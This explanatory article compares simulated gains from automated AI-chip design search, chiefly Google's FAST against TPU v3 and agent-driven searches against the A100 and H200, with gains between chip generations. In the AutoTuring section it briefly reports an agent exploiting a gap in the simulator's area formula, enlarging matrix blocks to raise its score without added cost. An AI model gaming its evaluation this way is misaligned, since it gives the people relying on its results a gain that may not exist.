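# Gains from Automated AI-Chip Design Search Compared with Gains Between Chip Generations

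## What is compared: searched designs, chip generations and measures of efficiency

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly for the arithmetic of neural networks. Examples include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), NVIDIA's datacentre GPUs and the chips that cloud companies such as Amazon design for themselves. Companies release accelerators in generations, each succeeding an older chip in the same product line. Over the past decade, successive generations have brought large gains in speed and in work done per unit of energy.

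Researchers have also automated part of chip design, using software that simulates thousands of candidate designs and keeps the best. Some of the resulting papers claim several times the efficiency of an existing chip. Companies announce similar multiples for their next generation of chips, but the two sets of figures can rest on different baselines, programs and kinds of evidence. The comparison matters for forecasts of AI progress because there may be a feedback loop in which better chips speed up AI research and better AI then designs better chips.

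### Inside an accelerator

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying many pairs of numbers and adding up the results. A matrix unit does this work. In a TPU, this unit is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers and adders in which each cell passes its data directly to its neighbour. In an ordinary processor, fetching and controlling the data takes far more energy than the multiplication itself. Jouppi (2025), a Google chip architect, states in the slides *Architectures for the AI Era* that a 256 × 256 array reuses each fetched number more than a hundred times and cuts the energy overhead per computation more than tenfold.

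A vector unit beside the matrix unit handles the steps that are not matrix multiplications, such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. Both units use a small, fast on-chip memory (SRAM). Most of the data, including the model's weights, stays in off-chip memory (DRAM). In datacentre chips, this is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies in the same package as the processor. Links connect each chip to others because large models do not fit on one.

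These stores differ greatly in size and speed. Ironwood, the 2025 TPU, has 128 MiB of on-chip vector memory and 192 GiB of off-chip HBM, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), so its HBM is about 1,500 times larger. The on-chip memory is faster, with about 22 times the bandwidth of HBM, according to *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. The same chapter says that HBM on the TPU v5p has about 25 times the bandwidth of a link to neighbouring chips.

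### Why moving data often costs more than arithmetic

Moving data over longer distances takes more energy. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, quote 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from off-chip DRAM, against a few picojoules for one floating-point operation on the chip, for an old manufacturing process of about 45 nm. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) cites measurements at 65 nm in which one DRAM access uses about as much energy as 200 multiply-accumulates (a multiplication plus an addition), and one SRAM access about as much as 6. The exact ratio varies with the process and the operation counted, but a DRAM access consistently takes more energy than arithmetic. Designers therefore try to fetch a number once and use it many times. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural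 Networks* (2017), a widely used tutorial, explains the layers of memory on an accelerator by their energy use, with data from a local register or a neighbouring cell taking one or two orders of magnitude less energy than data from DRAM.

Moving data also takes time, and a ratio called arithmetic intensity shows when this matters. It is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves. The speed a chip can reach is then

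achievable speed = min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* calculates this for the TPU v5e, which can do 197 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 820 billion bytes per second from HBM, a ratio of 240 operations per byte. A program that does more than 240 operations per byte is compute-bound, meaning the matrix unit limits its speed, while one that does fewer is memory-bound and leaves some of the matrix unit's capacity unused.

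Either arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth can limit a language model. The model first processes the whole prompt in one pass (prefill), which is usually compute-bound because many tokens share each weight that the chip reads. It then generates its answer one token at a time (decode). For a single user, decoding does roughly one operation per byte of weights, so a TPU v5e can reach at most about 1/240 of its peak arithmetic speed, and adding multipliers would not help. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that from 2012 to 2022 the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

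### The steps of an automated search

A search begins with a design space, the set of all designs it may consider. In practice this is a table of choices, such as the number of processing cells, the size of the matrix unit, the amount of on-chip memory and the number of memory channels. The number of combinations grows quickly. *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zhang, Huda and colleagues, 2022) describes FAST, a Google search tool whose sixteen hardware choices alone give about 10^13 combinations. At ten minutes per simulation, one computer would need some 190 million years to try them all.

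An optimiser chooses which designs to try, and a simulator estimates how fast each one would run a given neural network, how much power it would draw and how much silicon it would occupy. The optimiser may start with random designs, then use the results so far to choose more promising ones.

The simplest simulators are sets of formulas. *DNN-Chip Predictor* (2020) estimates energy as the number of multiply-accumulates times the energy of each, plus the number of accesses to each level of memory times the energy per access at that level. It estimates latency as a set-up time plus the longest of the times for DRAM transfers, on-chip buffer transfers and arithmetic, because these three can run at the same time.

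The search then scores the candidate, for example by speed divided by rated power, and rejects it if it exceeds an area or power limit or cannot run the software. The optimiser uses the score to propose another design. After thousands of rounds, the scores stop improving and the search returns its best candidate.

The search can only find designs that the table allows, so a search over array sizes will not produce a new kind of memory. The simulator's errors also tend to make the chosen design look better than it is, because picking the best of several thousand estimates favors those that are too optimistic.

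### Four meanings of "AI-designed"

Chip design runs through several stages, and "AI-designed" can refer to any of them.

- Architecture parameters come first. Here a search chooses the sizes and numbers of the chip's main parts, as FAST does. The output is a specification, and engineers still have to turn it into a chip. Gains appear as estimated speed or energy for whole neural networks.
- RTL (register-transfer level) is the code that describes the chip's logic. Language models can write it. The first test is whether the code behaves correctly, and only then do its speed, power and area matter.
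- Arithmetic circuits are small blocks such as adders and multipliers. A search can look for arrangements of logic gates that compute the same result with less area or delay.
- Floorplanning fixes where the large blocks go on the silicon. An algorithm that places them well shortens the wires between them, which can save power and let signals arrive sooner. The chip's functions stay the same.

An improvement to one part of a chip produces a smaller improvement in the whole chip. If a search finds a multiplier that is 10% smaller, and multipliers take up 20% of the chip, the chip shrinks by 2%. A claim that AI "designed" part of a chip is therefore of little use unless it includes which part and that part's share of the area, power or time.

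Design software placed cells and routed wires automatically long before machine learning entered the field, so the alternative to a searched design is usually one that engineers made with conventional tools, and seldom one drawn by hand.

### What changes between generations

A new chip generation combines several changes. One is the process node, the manufacturing technology, which is labeled with a nominal size such as 16 nm or 3 nm. A finer node fits more transistors into the same area. Until about 2004, power per area stayed constant as transistors shrank, because engineers could also lower the voltage (Dennard scaling). Jouppi notes that power per area has risen with each shrink since then.

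Some parts of a chip also improve more than others. *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs* (McLellan, 2021) summarises a paper by Google engineers that compares the energy of basic operations at 45 nm and 7 nm. On-chip memory access improved only 1.3 to 2.4 times, and wires less than twice. DRAM access improved 6.3 times because new packaging placed stacks of memory close to the processor. The 45 nm ratios between the energy of data movement and arithmetic are therefore only a rough guide to today's chips.

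Packaging and memory are separate sources of gains. Ma and Patterson list a bandwidth of 128 GB per second for one stack of the first HBM generation in 2013 and 2,048 GB per second for one stack of HBM4 in 2026. Makers can also join several dies in one package, as Google did with Ironwood's two compute dies.

The number format, meaning how many bits represent a number and how the chip uses them, also affects the comparison. Fewer bits mean smaller multipliers and less data to move. Jouppi and colleagues put Ironwood's peak at 2,307 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format BF16 and 4,614 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. Comparing the 8-bit figure with an older chip's 16-bit figure therefore includes a factor of two from the format alone, and that gain is useful only if the model stays accurate with 8-bit numbers.

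Engineers also improve the design itself. When Google built TPU v3, most of the team was still busy with TPU v2, so the engineers could change little of the logic. Jouppi recounts that they reworked the physical layout to make room for a second matrix unit in each core. Software can also speed up a chip that has already shipped. For example, a better compiler can merge two operations so that the intermediate result doesn't have to travel to DRAM and back.

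Automated search can produce only some of the gains seen between chip generations. It can replace manual design and parts of the software work, and it can decide how to use the transistors that a new process node provides, but it cannot provide the node itself. A same-process comparison, which models both designs on one node, excludes the manufacturing gain.

### Measures of efficiency

Performance per watt is the work a chip does per second divided by the power it draws, which equals work per joule. Perf/TDP replaces the measured power with the thermal design power (TDP), the sustained power for which the maker rates the chip and its cooling. This is useful when power measurements are unavailable, but it can mislead. For example, if two chips with a TDP of 500 watts each answer 1,000 requests per second, but one draws 400 watts and the other 300, they have the same Perf/TDP even though the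 second does a third more work per joule.

The numerator can be either peak or delivered performance. Peak performance is the number of operations per second that the hardware could do if every multiplier were always busy, and delivered performance is what a real program gets. NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 GPU lists a peak of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but only for matrices with a regular pattern of zeros. Without that pattern, the peak is half as high. How To Scale Your Model reports that the H100 usually reaches 80 to 85% of its claimed peak and that TPUs come closer to 95%. Decoding for a few users stays far below both percentages. Published series for chip generations often divide peak performance by TDP, and Jouppi and colleagues say they used this ratio in their own series instead of measurements on production work.

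Latency is the time from a request to its result. For language models, Ma and Patterson distinguish the time to the first token from the time to the complete answer. Throughput is the number of requests or tokens a system finishes per second. Batching, or processing several requests together, often raises throughput but also increases latency.

Suppose a chip takes 10 milliseconds to read a model's weights from memory, however many requests share them, and another 1 millisecond to process each request.

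| Requests in the batch | Time until all finish | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 ms | 91 |
| 10 | 20 ms | 500 |
| 100 | 110 ms | 909 |

On the same chip, going from 1 request at a time to 100 raises throughput tenfold and makes every user wait ten times as long.

Larger batches also raise both throughput and latency in real models. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates the best possible times for a 13-billion-parameter model on eight TPU v5e chips, assuming a compact cache of past tokens. As the batch grows from 1 to 64, the time per step rises from 4.2 to 17 milliseconds and throughput rises from 240 to 3,757 tokens per second. Compared with a batch of 64, a batch of 240 would triple the step time for only a fifth more throughput, and it would not fit in the chips' memory. Each system therefore has a curve of possible operating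 points. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, computes such curves of cost per token against generation speed. If a paper compares two chips at different batch sizes, part of the latency gain may come from the batch size.

Gains over different periods need a common scale, and an annual rate provides one:

annual rate = (gain)^(1/years) − 1.

If a hypothetical product line becomes four times as efficient in two years, its annual rate of improvement is 4^(1/2) − 1, or 100%. The same gain over four years is 41% a year. Published rates are worth checking with this formula. Jouppi and colleagues describe a 3,600-fold rise in the peak performance of whole TPU supercomputers over eight years as nearly 100% a year, but the formula gives about 178%. A searched design is a single step from one design to another, so it has no natural number of years to put into the formula. Its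 gain can be treated as a rate only if someone can repeat the step.

### Three questions for any reported gain

A new design may look good because the baseline is old, uses an older manufacturing process or runs poorly tuned software. Zhang and colleagues assumed the same process for their baseline, TPU v3, as for their searched designs, and ran both through the same simulator so that its optimistic estimates would favour both. A comparison with the newest chip on the market would measure something different.

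The comparison also depends on which workloads the chips run. A chip that a search has fitted to one neural network can leave out whatever that network does not use, while a commercial chip has to serve many networks. Workloads also change over time. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that designing, making and deploying an accelerator takes two to three years. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, went from publication to 21% of Google's production workload in 15 months, and its share was 74% by 2026. A design tuned closely to one year's networks may reach the datacentre after they have gone out of use.

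The gain from a searched design can be estimated in a simulator or measured on a finished chip. A simulator can be checked against existing chips, but a searched design usually differs enough from all of them that the simulator's errors are harder to know. Turning the simulated design into a working chip requires RTL, physical layout, tape-out (sending the finished design to the factory) and software, and each step can reduce the predicted gain. Measurements on a finished chip show how it performs on the programs tested, but not, by themselves, how much of the result came from the search.

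## A simulated search in detail: Google's FAST against TPU v3

FAST searches for designs of inference chips, which run finished neural networks but do not train them. Zhang and colleagues compared its designs with TPU v3, an accelerator Google was already using, and reported an average 3.7-fold gain in Perf/TDP. They also published the dimensions of two winning designs and the effect of removing individual features from one, so readers can trace much of the gain to its causes.

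### The networks that TPU v3 ran poorly

Google deployed TPU v3 in the last quarter of 2018 for both training and inference (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021, *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*). Its engineers could not have designed it with BERT or EfficientNet in mind. BERT, a language model that Google uses in its search engine, became public in October 2018, and EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers, followed in 2019.

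EfficientNet saves arithmetic with depthwise convolutions. An ordinary convolution mixes all the channels of an image (its colours at first, and later the features the network extracts), while a depthwise convolution filters each channel separately. With a 3 × 3 filter, each channel has only nine weights, which fill at most 9 of the 128 rows in TPU v3's matrix array. In EfficientNet-B7, the largest model of the family, depthwise convolutions account for 5% of the arithmetic but 65% of the running time. TPU v3 reaches only 14.8% of its peak speed on this model, so a chip with the same peak and no idle multipliers would be 6.75 times as fast.

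Memory is a second bottleneck. If every layer writes its results to DRAM, the EfficientNet models do 13 to 35 operations per byte moved, but TPU v3 needs 137 to keep its multipliers busy.

BERT uses the chip more efficiently, as long as its inputs are short. Its large matrix multiplications run at 65 to 75% of peak speed. Attention, the step that compares every token with every other, is less efficient, and the softmax inside it reaches less than 1% of peak. The computation in both grows with the square of the input length, so they take up most of the time on long inputs.

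Engineers can also reduce such a mismatch by changing the network. In *Searching for Fast Model Families on Datacenter Accelerators*, Li, Tan and colleagues searched over image classifiers instead of chips. They found one that matches B7's accuracy and is nearly 1.6 times as fast on the same hardware, processing 128 images on TPU v3 in 396 milliseconds compared with B7's 621. Some of FAST's advantage over TPU v3 on EfficientNet therefore comes from how poorly that network suits TPU v3.

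### What the search could change

FAST makes three kinds of choice. The first is the chip's datapath, meaning its arithmetic units, memories and connections. Each candidate design has a grid of processing elements and an optional large memory that they all share. Each element contains a matrix array, a vector unit and small local memories. The matrix array can range from 1 × 1 to 256 × 256, and the shared memory from nothing to 256 MB. Within these ranges, a candidate can approximate a TPU, which has a few large arrays, or a research chip made of hundreds of single multipliers.

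The schedule determines which part of the chip does which part of the work, and in what order. Operation fusion determines which data stay on the chip between one layer and the next. Zhang and colleagues put the number of possible schedules for a medium-sized network at about 10^2000 and the number of fusion choices at 10^300. Multiplying these by the 10^13 datapaths gives their cited design space of up to 10^2300. Nearly all of that number comes from software choices, and it includes schedules no engineer would consider.

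Each trial has three steps.

1. Vizier, Google's general-purpose optimisation service, proposes a datapath and restricts the schedules to families that are known to work well.
2. The simulator runs the network on the proposed chip, with a tool called Timeloop looking for the best schedule for each large operation.
3. A solver decides which data to keep in the shared memory, and the simulator recalculates speed and power.

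The third step is an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each layer's inputs, outputs and weights. In simplified form, the time for a layer is

time = max(time with all data on the chip, time with all data in DRAM − time saved by the data kept on the chip).

The solver minimises the sum of these times while ensuring that the kept data fits in the shared memory. Because of the first term in the formula, keeping more of a layer's data on the chip brings no further gain once arithmetic limits the layer's speed. FAST keeps an intermediate result only if the next operation uses it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this restriction to their simulator, and it probably reduces speed somewhat.

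Each experiment ran 5,000 trials, and each trial took between ten minutes and two hours. Running them one at a time on a single machine would take between 35 days and 14 months. The 5,000 trials cover only about one in two billion of the possible datapaths, so the result depends on how well the optimiser chooses which designs to try. In a comparison on EfficientNet-B7, an algorithm called Linear Combination Swarm outperformed Vizier's default method and random sampling after 2,000 trials.

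### The baseline is also a simulation

Zhang and colleagues started from Google's internal TPU simulator. On their test networks, its speed estimates were on average within 8.2 ± 2.7% of TPU v3's measured speed, but they tended to be slightly too high, so the team used a simulated TPU v3 as the baseline.

FAST's TPU v3 baseline takes 609 milliseconds to process 128 images with EfficientNet-B7. Li and colleagues measured 621 milliseconds, a difference of 2% if both figures refer to a whole chip, so the baseline is not artificially slow. The simulator's accuracy on the searched designs is harder to judge, because those designs have far more and far smaller arrays than any chip on which Google had tested the simulator.

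Zhang and colleagues estimated area and power with formulas fitted to production chips on a sub-10-nm process. They modeled TPU v3 on the same process, so the Perf/TDP gains exclude improvements in manufacturing. They also exclude any effect of a smaller number format, because the search does not change the networks or their accuracy.

The study bases rated power (TDP) on a worst case in which every component is fully active at once. Jouppi and Swing (2023) report in *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support* that TPU v4, the successor to TPU v3, typically uses about 200 watts, and that its TDP is higher so that the chip never has to slow down.

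The worst-case assumption affects which designs win. An extra layer of local memory (L2) can save energy in normal use, but it adds to the worst case, and the search left it out. The assumption probably also overstates the searched designs' advantage over TPU v3. On B7, TPU v3 keeps 14% of its multipliers busy and the two published designs keep more than 60% busy, so TPU v3 would stay further below its rated power. The gain in measured performance per watt would then be smaller than the gain in Perf/TDP, although fewer DRAM accesses would offset some of the difference in designs that rely on fusion.

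### Specialised designs and a shared one

The 3.7-times average is for designs that FAST tuned to one workload each. Zhang and colleagues tested thirteen workloads, and eight were EfficientNets, the models with the most room for improvement. The headline gains are 6.4 times for EfficientNet and 2.7 times for BERT, but they vary within each family. The gain for B7, the largest EfficientNet, is 3.9 times. BERT's is 2.7 times with inputs of 1,024 tokens and only 1.8 times with 128. The search also improved on strong baselines, with gains of 2.3 and 2.7 times for two text-recognition networks that already ran efficiently on TPUs. By comparison, MAGNet, an earlier search tool, improved performance per watt by 1.75 times at best.

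A smaller suite has five workloads: EfficientNet-B7, the older image classifier ResNet-50, the two text-recognition networks and BERT with long inputs. Separate designs for each workload gain 2.8 times on average, while a single design for all five gains 2.4 times, about 15% less, because the networks need different hardware. Large arrays do more arithmetic per watt and per square millimetre when they are full, but depthwise convolutions and attention leave them partly empty, and a shared chip can have only one array size and one amount of memory.

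The 2.4 figure is the fairer one to compare with the gain between commercial generations, since a commercial chip also runs many networks. However, it covers only five networks, all of which were known before the search began.

Zhang and colleagues also searched for speed alone, with throughput gains of 3.8 times for designs built for one workload and 3.1 times for a shared design. This search could use about twice the rated power and 1.7 times the area of the redrawn TPU v3, roughly the room that a new process node would give the next chip. The throughput gains therefore partly reflect the extra power and area, and do not measure efficiency.

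### Where the gain comes from

Zhang and colleagues describe two designs that FAST found for EfficientNet-B7. Both reach 3.9 times the Perf/TDP of the modelled TPU v3, but in different ways.

| | Modelled TPU v3 | FAST-Large | FAST-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power, as a share of the limit | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Area, as a share of the limit | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | 123 | 131 | 32 |
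| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 900 | 448 | 448 |
| Matrix arrays | 4 of 128 × 128 | 64 of 32 × 32 | 8 of 64 × 32 |
| Shared on-chip memory | 2 × 16 MiB | 128 MiB | 8 MiB |
| Share of multipliers in use | 14% | 61% | 74% |
| Images per second | 210 | 733 | 241 |

FAST-Large has exactly as many multipliers as TPU v3, divided into 64 small arrays instead of four large ones. A depthwise convolution that fills 9 of the 128 rows in a TPU v3 array fills 9 of the 32 rows in a FAST-Large array. But FAST-Large has only half of TPU v3's memory bandwidth, and before fusion it would spend 63% of its time waiting for DRAM. Its 128 MiB of shared memory lets the solver keep many intermediate results and weights on the chip. This raises the arithmetic intensity from 63 to 383 operations per byte, above the 292 the design needs to run at full speed, and cuts the waiting time to 9%.

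FAST-Small uses no fusion. It has the same bandwidth as FAST-Large but a quarter of the multipliers, so it needs only 73 operations per byte to keep them busy. Its throughput is barely higher than TPU v3's, at less than a third of the rated power.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced features of FAST-Large, one at a time, with those of TPU v3. The table gives each variant's Perf/TDP relative to the redrawn TPU v3.

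| | EfficientNet-B7 | ResNet-50 | BERT, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAST-Large | 4.27 | 2.95 | 2.39 |
| With 16 MB of shared memory | 2.26 | 2.20 | 1.22 |
| Without fusion | 1.91 | 1.74 | 1.05 |
| With 128 × 128 arrays | 2.69 | 1.41 | 1.35 |
| With 32 KB local memories | 3.20 | 2.26 | 1.83 |

Fusion matters most for B7 and BERT, and BERT's gain almost disappears without it. Array size matters most for ResNet-50. Removing fusion reduces the gains more than shrinking the memory does, because without fusion a large memory still adds to the rated power but doesn't increase speed.

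The individual contributions do not multiply to the total gain because they depend on one another. For B7, the four reversals reduce Perf/TDP by factors of 1.9, 2.2, 1.6 and 1.3. The product of these factors is about 9, more than twice the actual gain of 4.27. Small arrays help only if fusion removes the wait for memory, and fusion needs the large memory. A search that could change only the hardware or only the software would therefore have found a much smaller gain.

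Some of these numbers are not quite consistent. FAST-Large gains 3.9 times on B7 in the description of the design and 4.27 times here. It also gains 2.95 times on ResNet-50, more than the 2.65 times of the design tuned for ResNet-50, even though the search tuned FAST-Large for B7. Either the two sets of results come from different settings, or 5,000 trials did not find the best chip for ResNet-50. Differences of around 10% between FAST's designs are therefore hard to interpret, and the 15% loss from generality is not much larger.

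Software alone accounts for a considerable part of the speedup. With TPU v3's datapath unchanged, FAST's schedules and fusion give a modelled speedup of 1.7 times. Zhang and colleagues call this figure optimistic because the real chip may not be able to run those schedules without hardware changes. If some of the speedup did carry over to the real chip, Google could get it by improving the compiler, without building a new chip, and the searched hardware would have a smaller advantage over a well-tuned TPU v3.

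### Latency and batch size

The largest ratio in the study is in latency. TPU v3 takes 609 milliseconds to return a batch of EfficientNet-B7 results, about 55 times as long as FAST-Large, which takes 11. Throughput is 3.5 times higher on FAST-Large, at 733 images per second compared with 210.

The rest of the difference comes from the batch size. TPU v3 has two cores that process 64 images each, so 128 images are in progress at once, while FAST-Large processes 8. In both cases

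latency = images in progress / images per second,

which gives 128/210 = 0.61 seconds for TPU v3 and 8/733 = 0.011 seconds for FAST-Large. The smaller batch contributes a factor of 16 and the higher throughput a factor of 3.5.

Zhang and colleagues do not report results for TPU v3 at a batch size of 8 images. If it kept its throughput at that size, its latency would be 38 milliseconds. It would probably lose some throughput, because small batches use less of its large arrays, so the latency gap at equal batch size is between 3.5 and 55 times.

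The design nevertheless helps make the small batch efficient. Intermediate results grow in proportion to the batch, and the most demanding layer of B7 needs 41 MiB for a single image. With 8 images, enough of the data fits into 128 MiB for fusion to remove most of the waiting, and the small arrays stay reasonably full. FAST-Large can therefore return results quickly while remaining efficient, and it stays below the 15 milliseconds that MLPerf, an industry benchmark, allows for image classification.

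FAST-Small has the same Perf/TDP as FAST-Large, but it processes 64 images at a time and takes 265 milliseconds, 24 times as long. Latency and efficiency can vary almost independently, so a forecast based on computation per watt should use the factor of 3.9 rather than the factor of 55.

### From specification to chip

Zhang and colleagues did not build any of these designs or estimate how much of the gain would remain in a working chip. Besides building the hardware, engineers would have to write a compiler that finds the schedules and fusion choices automatically.

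The designs also lack some of TPU v3's features, including support for training across thousands of chips, so a company that replaced TPU v3 with FAST-Large would need other hardware to train its models. If the modelled power and area of TPU v3 include circuits needed only for training, part of the gain comes from leaving those out, which an engineer designing an inference chip by hand would also do.

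### Break-even volumes

A specialised chip is worth building only if the savings cover the cost of designing it. Zhang and colleagues calculate the return on investment (ROI) as

ROI = cost of the baseline chips × (1 − 1/S) / one-off cost of the new design,

where S is the gain in performance per unit of cost. The cost of the baseline chips includes both buying and running them, and the project breaks even at an ROI of 1. Raising S has diminishing returns. A chip twice as cost-effective as the baseline saves half of the baseline's cost, and no gain, however large, can save more than all of it. By this formula, 8,000 chips with a gain of 1.5 times return more than 2,000 chips with a gain of 100 times.

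For chips designed for a single workload, the break-even volume ranges from 2,164 chips for EfficientNet-B7 to 3,534 for BERT with short inputs. An ROI of 8 would take eight times as many. Large companies deploy accelerators in such numbers. Microsoft, for example, used 1,632 reprogrammable chips in a pilot for its Bing search engine alone.

The estimate rests on several substitutions.

- Perf/TDP stands in for performance per unit of cost, because Google does not publish what its chips cost.
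- The price of the baseline comes from an NVIDIA server with eight A100 GPUs at a list price of $199,000. List prices include the seller's margin, so Google's own cost per TPU is probably lower, and the savings from replacing one would be smaller.
- Each chip stays in use for three years.
- The design takes 65 engineer-years, the average of a research test chip (12.5) and Tesla's chip for driver assistance (117). At $396,000 per engineer-year, this comes to about $26 million, before masks and licences.

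The break-even volume is proportional to the one-off cost, so tripling that cost triples the number of chips needed. Zhang and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration, and consider it conservative because it omits any revenue from faster answers and any growth in demand.

By the same calculation, the shared design breaks even at 2,792 chips, while the five specialised designs together need about 12,700. (Zhang and colleagues list the 2,792 figure next to a gain of 2.82 times, but the formula gives that figure only with a gain of about 2.4.) A company that chose the shared design would give up about 15% in efficiency but need less than a quarter of the chips to recover its costs. Zhang and colleagues also expect the shared design to be more profitable, and they see specialised chips as a niche beside general-purpose ones.

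The choice of baseline also affects the economics. Jouppi and Swing state that TPU v4 had been in production since 2020, two years before the FAST study appeared, so the realistic alternative to a searched chip was by then TPU v4. If TPU v4 were twice as efficient as TPU v3 at the same cost per chip, the B7 design's gain would fall from 3.9 times to just under 2 times, and its break-even volume would rise from 2,164 to about 3,300 chips.

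## Other simulated and pre-silicon results, from parameter search to AI agents

FAST's average gain of 3.7 times over TPU v3 is at the upper end of the range for AI accelerators designed by automated search. Other studies that compare against an existing chip report average gains of 1.06 to 3.4 times, on metrics ranging from latency to performance per watt. Many studies have no such baseline and only compare one search method with another.

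### Parameter searches before language models

NVIDIA's MAGNet (2019) generates accelerators from an adjustable template, and its developers demonstrated it on three image-recognition networks. The FAST paper reports a 1.75-fold gain in performance per watt for MAGNet, but that figure is a best case, whereas FAST's 3.7-fold gain is an average.

*Apollo* (Yazdanbakhsh, Angermueller and colleagues, 2021) searched for accelerator designs for a range of neural networks under different design limits. Its best designs were up to 24.6% faster than those a standard optimiser found in the same design space. Because the baseline was another automated search, the result doesn't show how either set of designs would compare with a chip designed by engineers.

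*Data-Driven Offline Optimization for Architecting Hardware Accelerators* (Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues, 2022) describes PRIME, a tool that learns from the logs of earlier simulations and proposes new designs without running the simulator again. It learns pessimistic estimates for unfamiliar designs to avoid choosing ones whose performance it would otherwise overestimate. Its accelerators for single networks were 1.54 times as fast as those from simulator-driven searches. Compared with Google's EdgeTPU, a small chip for inference on devices, they reduced simulated latency by an average factor of 2.69 over nine networks. The factor was 11.84 on one recurrent network but only 1.85 on the MobileNet image classifiers, for which engineers had optimised the EdgeTPU.

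Krishnan, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues (2023) compared reinforcement learning, Bayesian optimisation and other families of search algorithm in *ArchGym*, with more than 21,000 experiments on memory controllers, neural-network accelerators and chips for virtual reality. They found that the different families reached equally good designs if they had enough simulations and well-chosen settings. Any of them could fail with poor settings, which the researchers call the hyperparameter lottery. A paper that tunes its own algorithm carefully but runs competing algorithms on default settings can therefore report a large lead that comes from the tuning. The design space and the baseline probably affect the size of the final gain more than the algorithm does, while the algorithm has more effect on how many simulations are needed to reach it.

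### An agent with and without the names of the parts

In much of the 2026 work, the optimiser is a language-model agent, a program in which a language model proposes designs, runs the simulator, reads the results and decides what to try next. *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo, 2026) describes one called AutoTuring. It starts from NVIDIA's A100 GPU and can change 15 parameters, including the number of cores, the shape and speed of the matrix units and the size of the caches. The workload is nine 16-bit matrix multiplications from a profile of a newer GPU, the H200. Some resemble decoding and spend most of their time waiting for memory, while others keep the arithmetic units busy.

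A modified version of the simulator LLMCompass estimates the area and speed of every candidate. It also models the A100 and H200, so the baselines are simulated, as in FAST. The best design the search found completes the nine multiplications in 709.9 microseconds, which is 1.28 times as fast as the modelled A100 (910.3 microseconds) and 1.06 times as fast as the modelled H200 (750.1 microseconds).

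The comparison with the A100 spans two manufacturing processes. Candidates may occupy up to about 701 mm², the A100's area at 7 nm, but they use the newer 4N process, on which the A100's circuits would need only 515 mm². That leaves 186 mm² for more circuits. Every candidate also has a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second, while the A100 as sold has 2,048. Sharan and colleagues do not make clear whether their modelled A100 has the higher bandwidth. The H200 is the fairer baseline because it uses the 4N process and has a bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second.

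Even the 6% lead over the H200 is uncertain. *LUMINA* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a different version of the same simulator and puts the simulator's error at up to 10% against real hardware. Some of that error cancels when the simulator models both chips, but errors that favour particular features do not. In one run that Sharan and colleagues quote, the agent's largest single improvement was about 12% of the search's score. The agent had found that the area formula ignores the shape of the blocks a matrix unit processes at once, so it enlarged them without increasing the calculated area. On a real chip, larger blocks would probably need more wiring and more storage for inputs and results, so part of this improvement could disappear.

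The study's main experiment tests whether the agent uses knowledge about chips or merely searches well. The researchers gave the agent the same problem again with all the names removed. The parameters were called x0 to x14, each between 0 and 1, and the simulator's counters had no labels. In half of the experiments, a second agent, the critic, reviewed the results after each round and recommended what to try next. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

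| Setting | Best run (µs) | Average run (µs) | Simulations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names shown | 709.9 | 718.9 | 58 |
| Names shown, with critic | 713.8 | 744.2 | 128 |
| Names hidden, with critic | 719.3 | 781.0 | 151 |
| Names hidden | 750.1 | 819.9 | 194 |

Without a critic, the agent that saw the names found designs 12.3% faster on average and used 70% fewer simulations. The agent without names matched the H200 in its best run, but its average design was 9% slower. The choice of search method therefore changed the result by more than the margin over the H200.

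The critic improved the average result of the agent without names by 4.7% but made the other agent slightly worse, and the two agents' best designs ended up within 0.8% of each other. The researchers suggest that many different designs in this space are almost equally good, so an agent can find a good one without understanding what it changes. This fits ArchGym's finding, although five or six runs per setting are too few for firm conclusions. Sharan and colleagues attribute the design's lead over the H200 to specialisation in nine multiplications and do not claim that it is a better accelerator overall. They also left power out of the search's objective, so the result can't be converted into performance per watt.

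### LUMINA and the A100

LUMINA gives the language model a more structured task. The model reads the simulator's source code to work out which parameters affect which results, and the system makes small test changes to measure how strong each effect is. After every simulation, the system enlarges the resource that delays the program most and shrinks a less critical one to save area. The researchers also added their own rules to correct recurring mistakes. On multiple-choice questions about tuning parameters, the best of the three models they tested answered 40% correctly without these rules and 63% with them.

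Zhang, Ma and colleagues compared search methods on a design space of 4.7 million variants of a server with eight GPUs, running GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They allowed each method only 20 simulations because 20 take about a week. LUMINA found six designs that beat the modelled A100 on area, time to first token and time per later token, while the conventional search methods found none.

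The best-balanced design has 64 cores instead of the A100's 108. Each core has larger matrix arrays (32 × 32 instead of 16 × 16), and the chip has twice as many links to other chips and six memory channels instead of five. It takes up 23% less area and produces the first token 1.39 times as fast, or 1.81 times as fast per unit of area.

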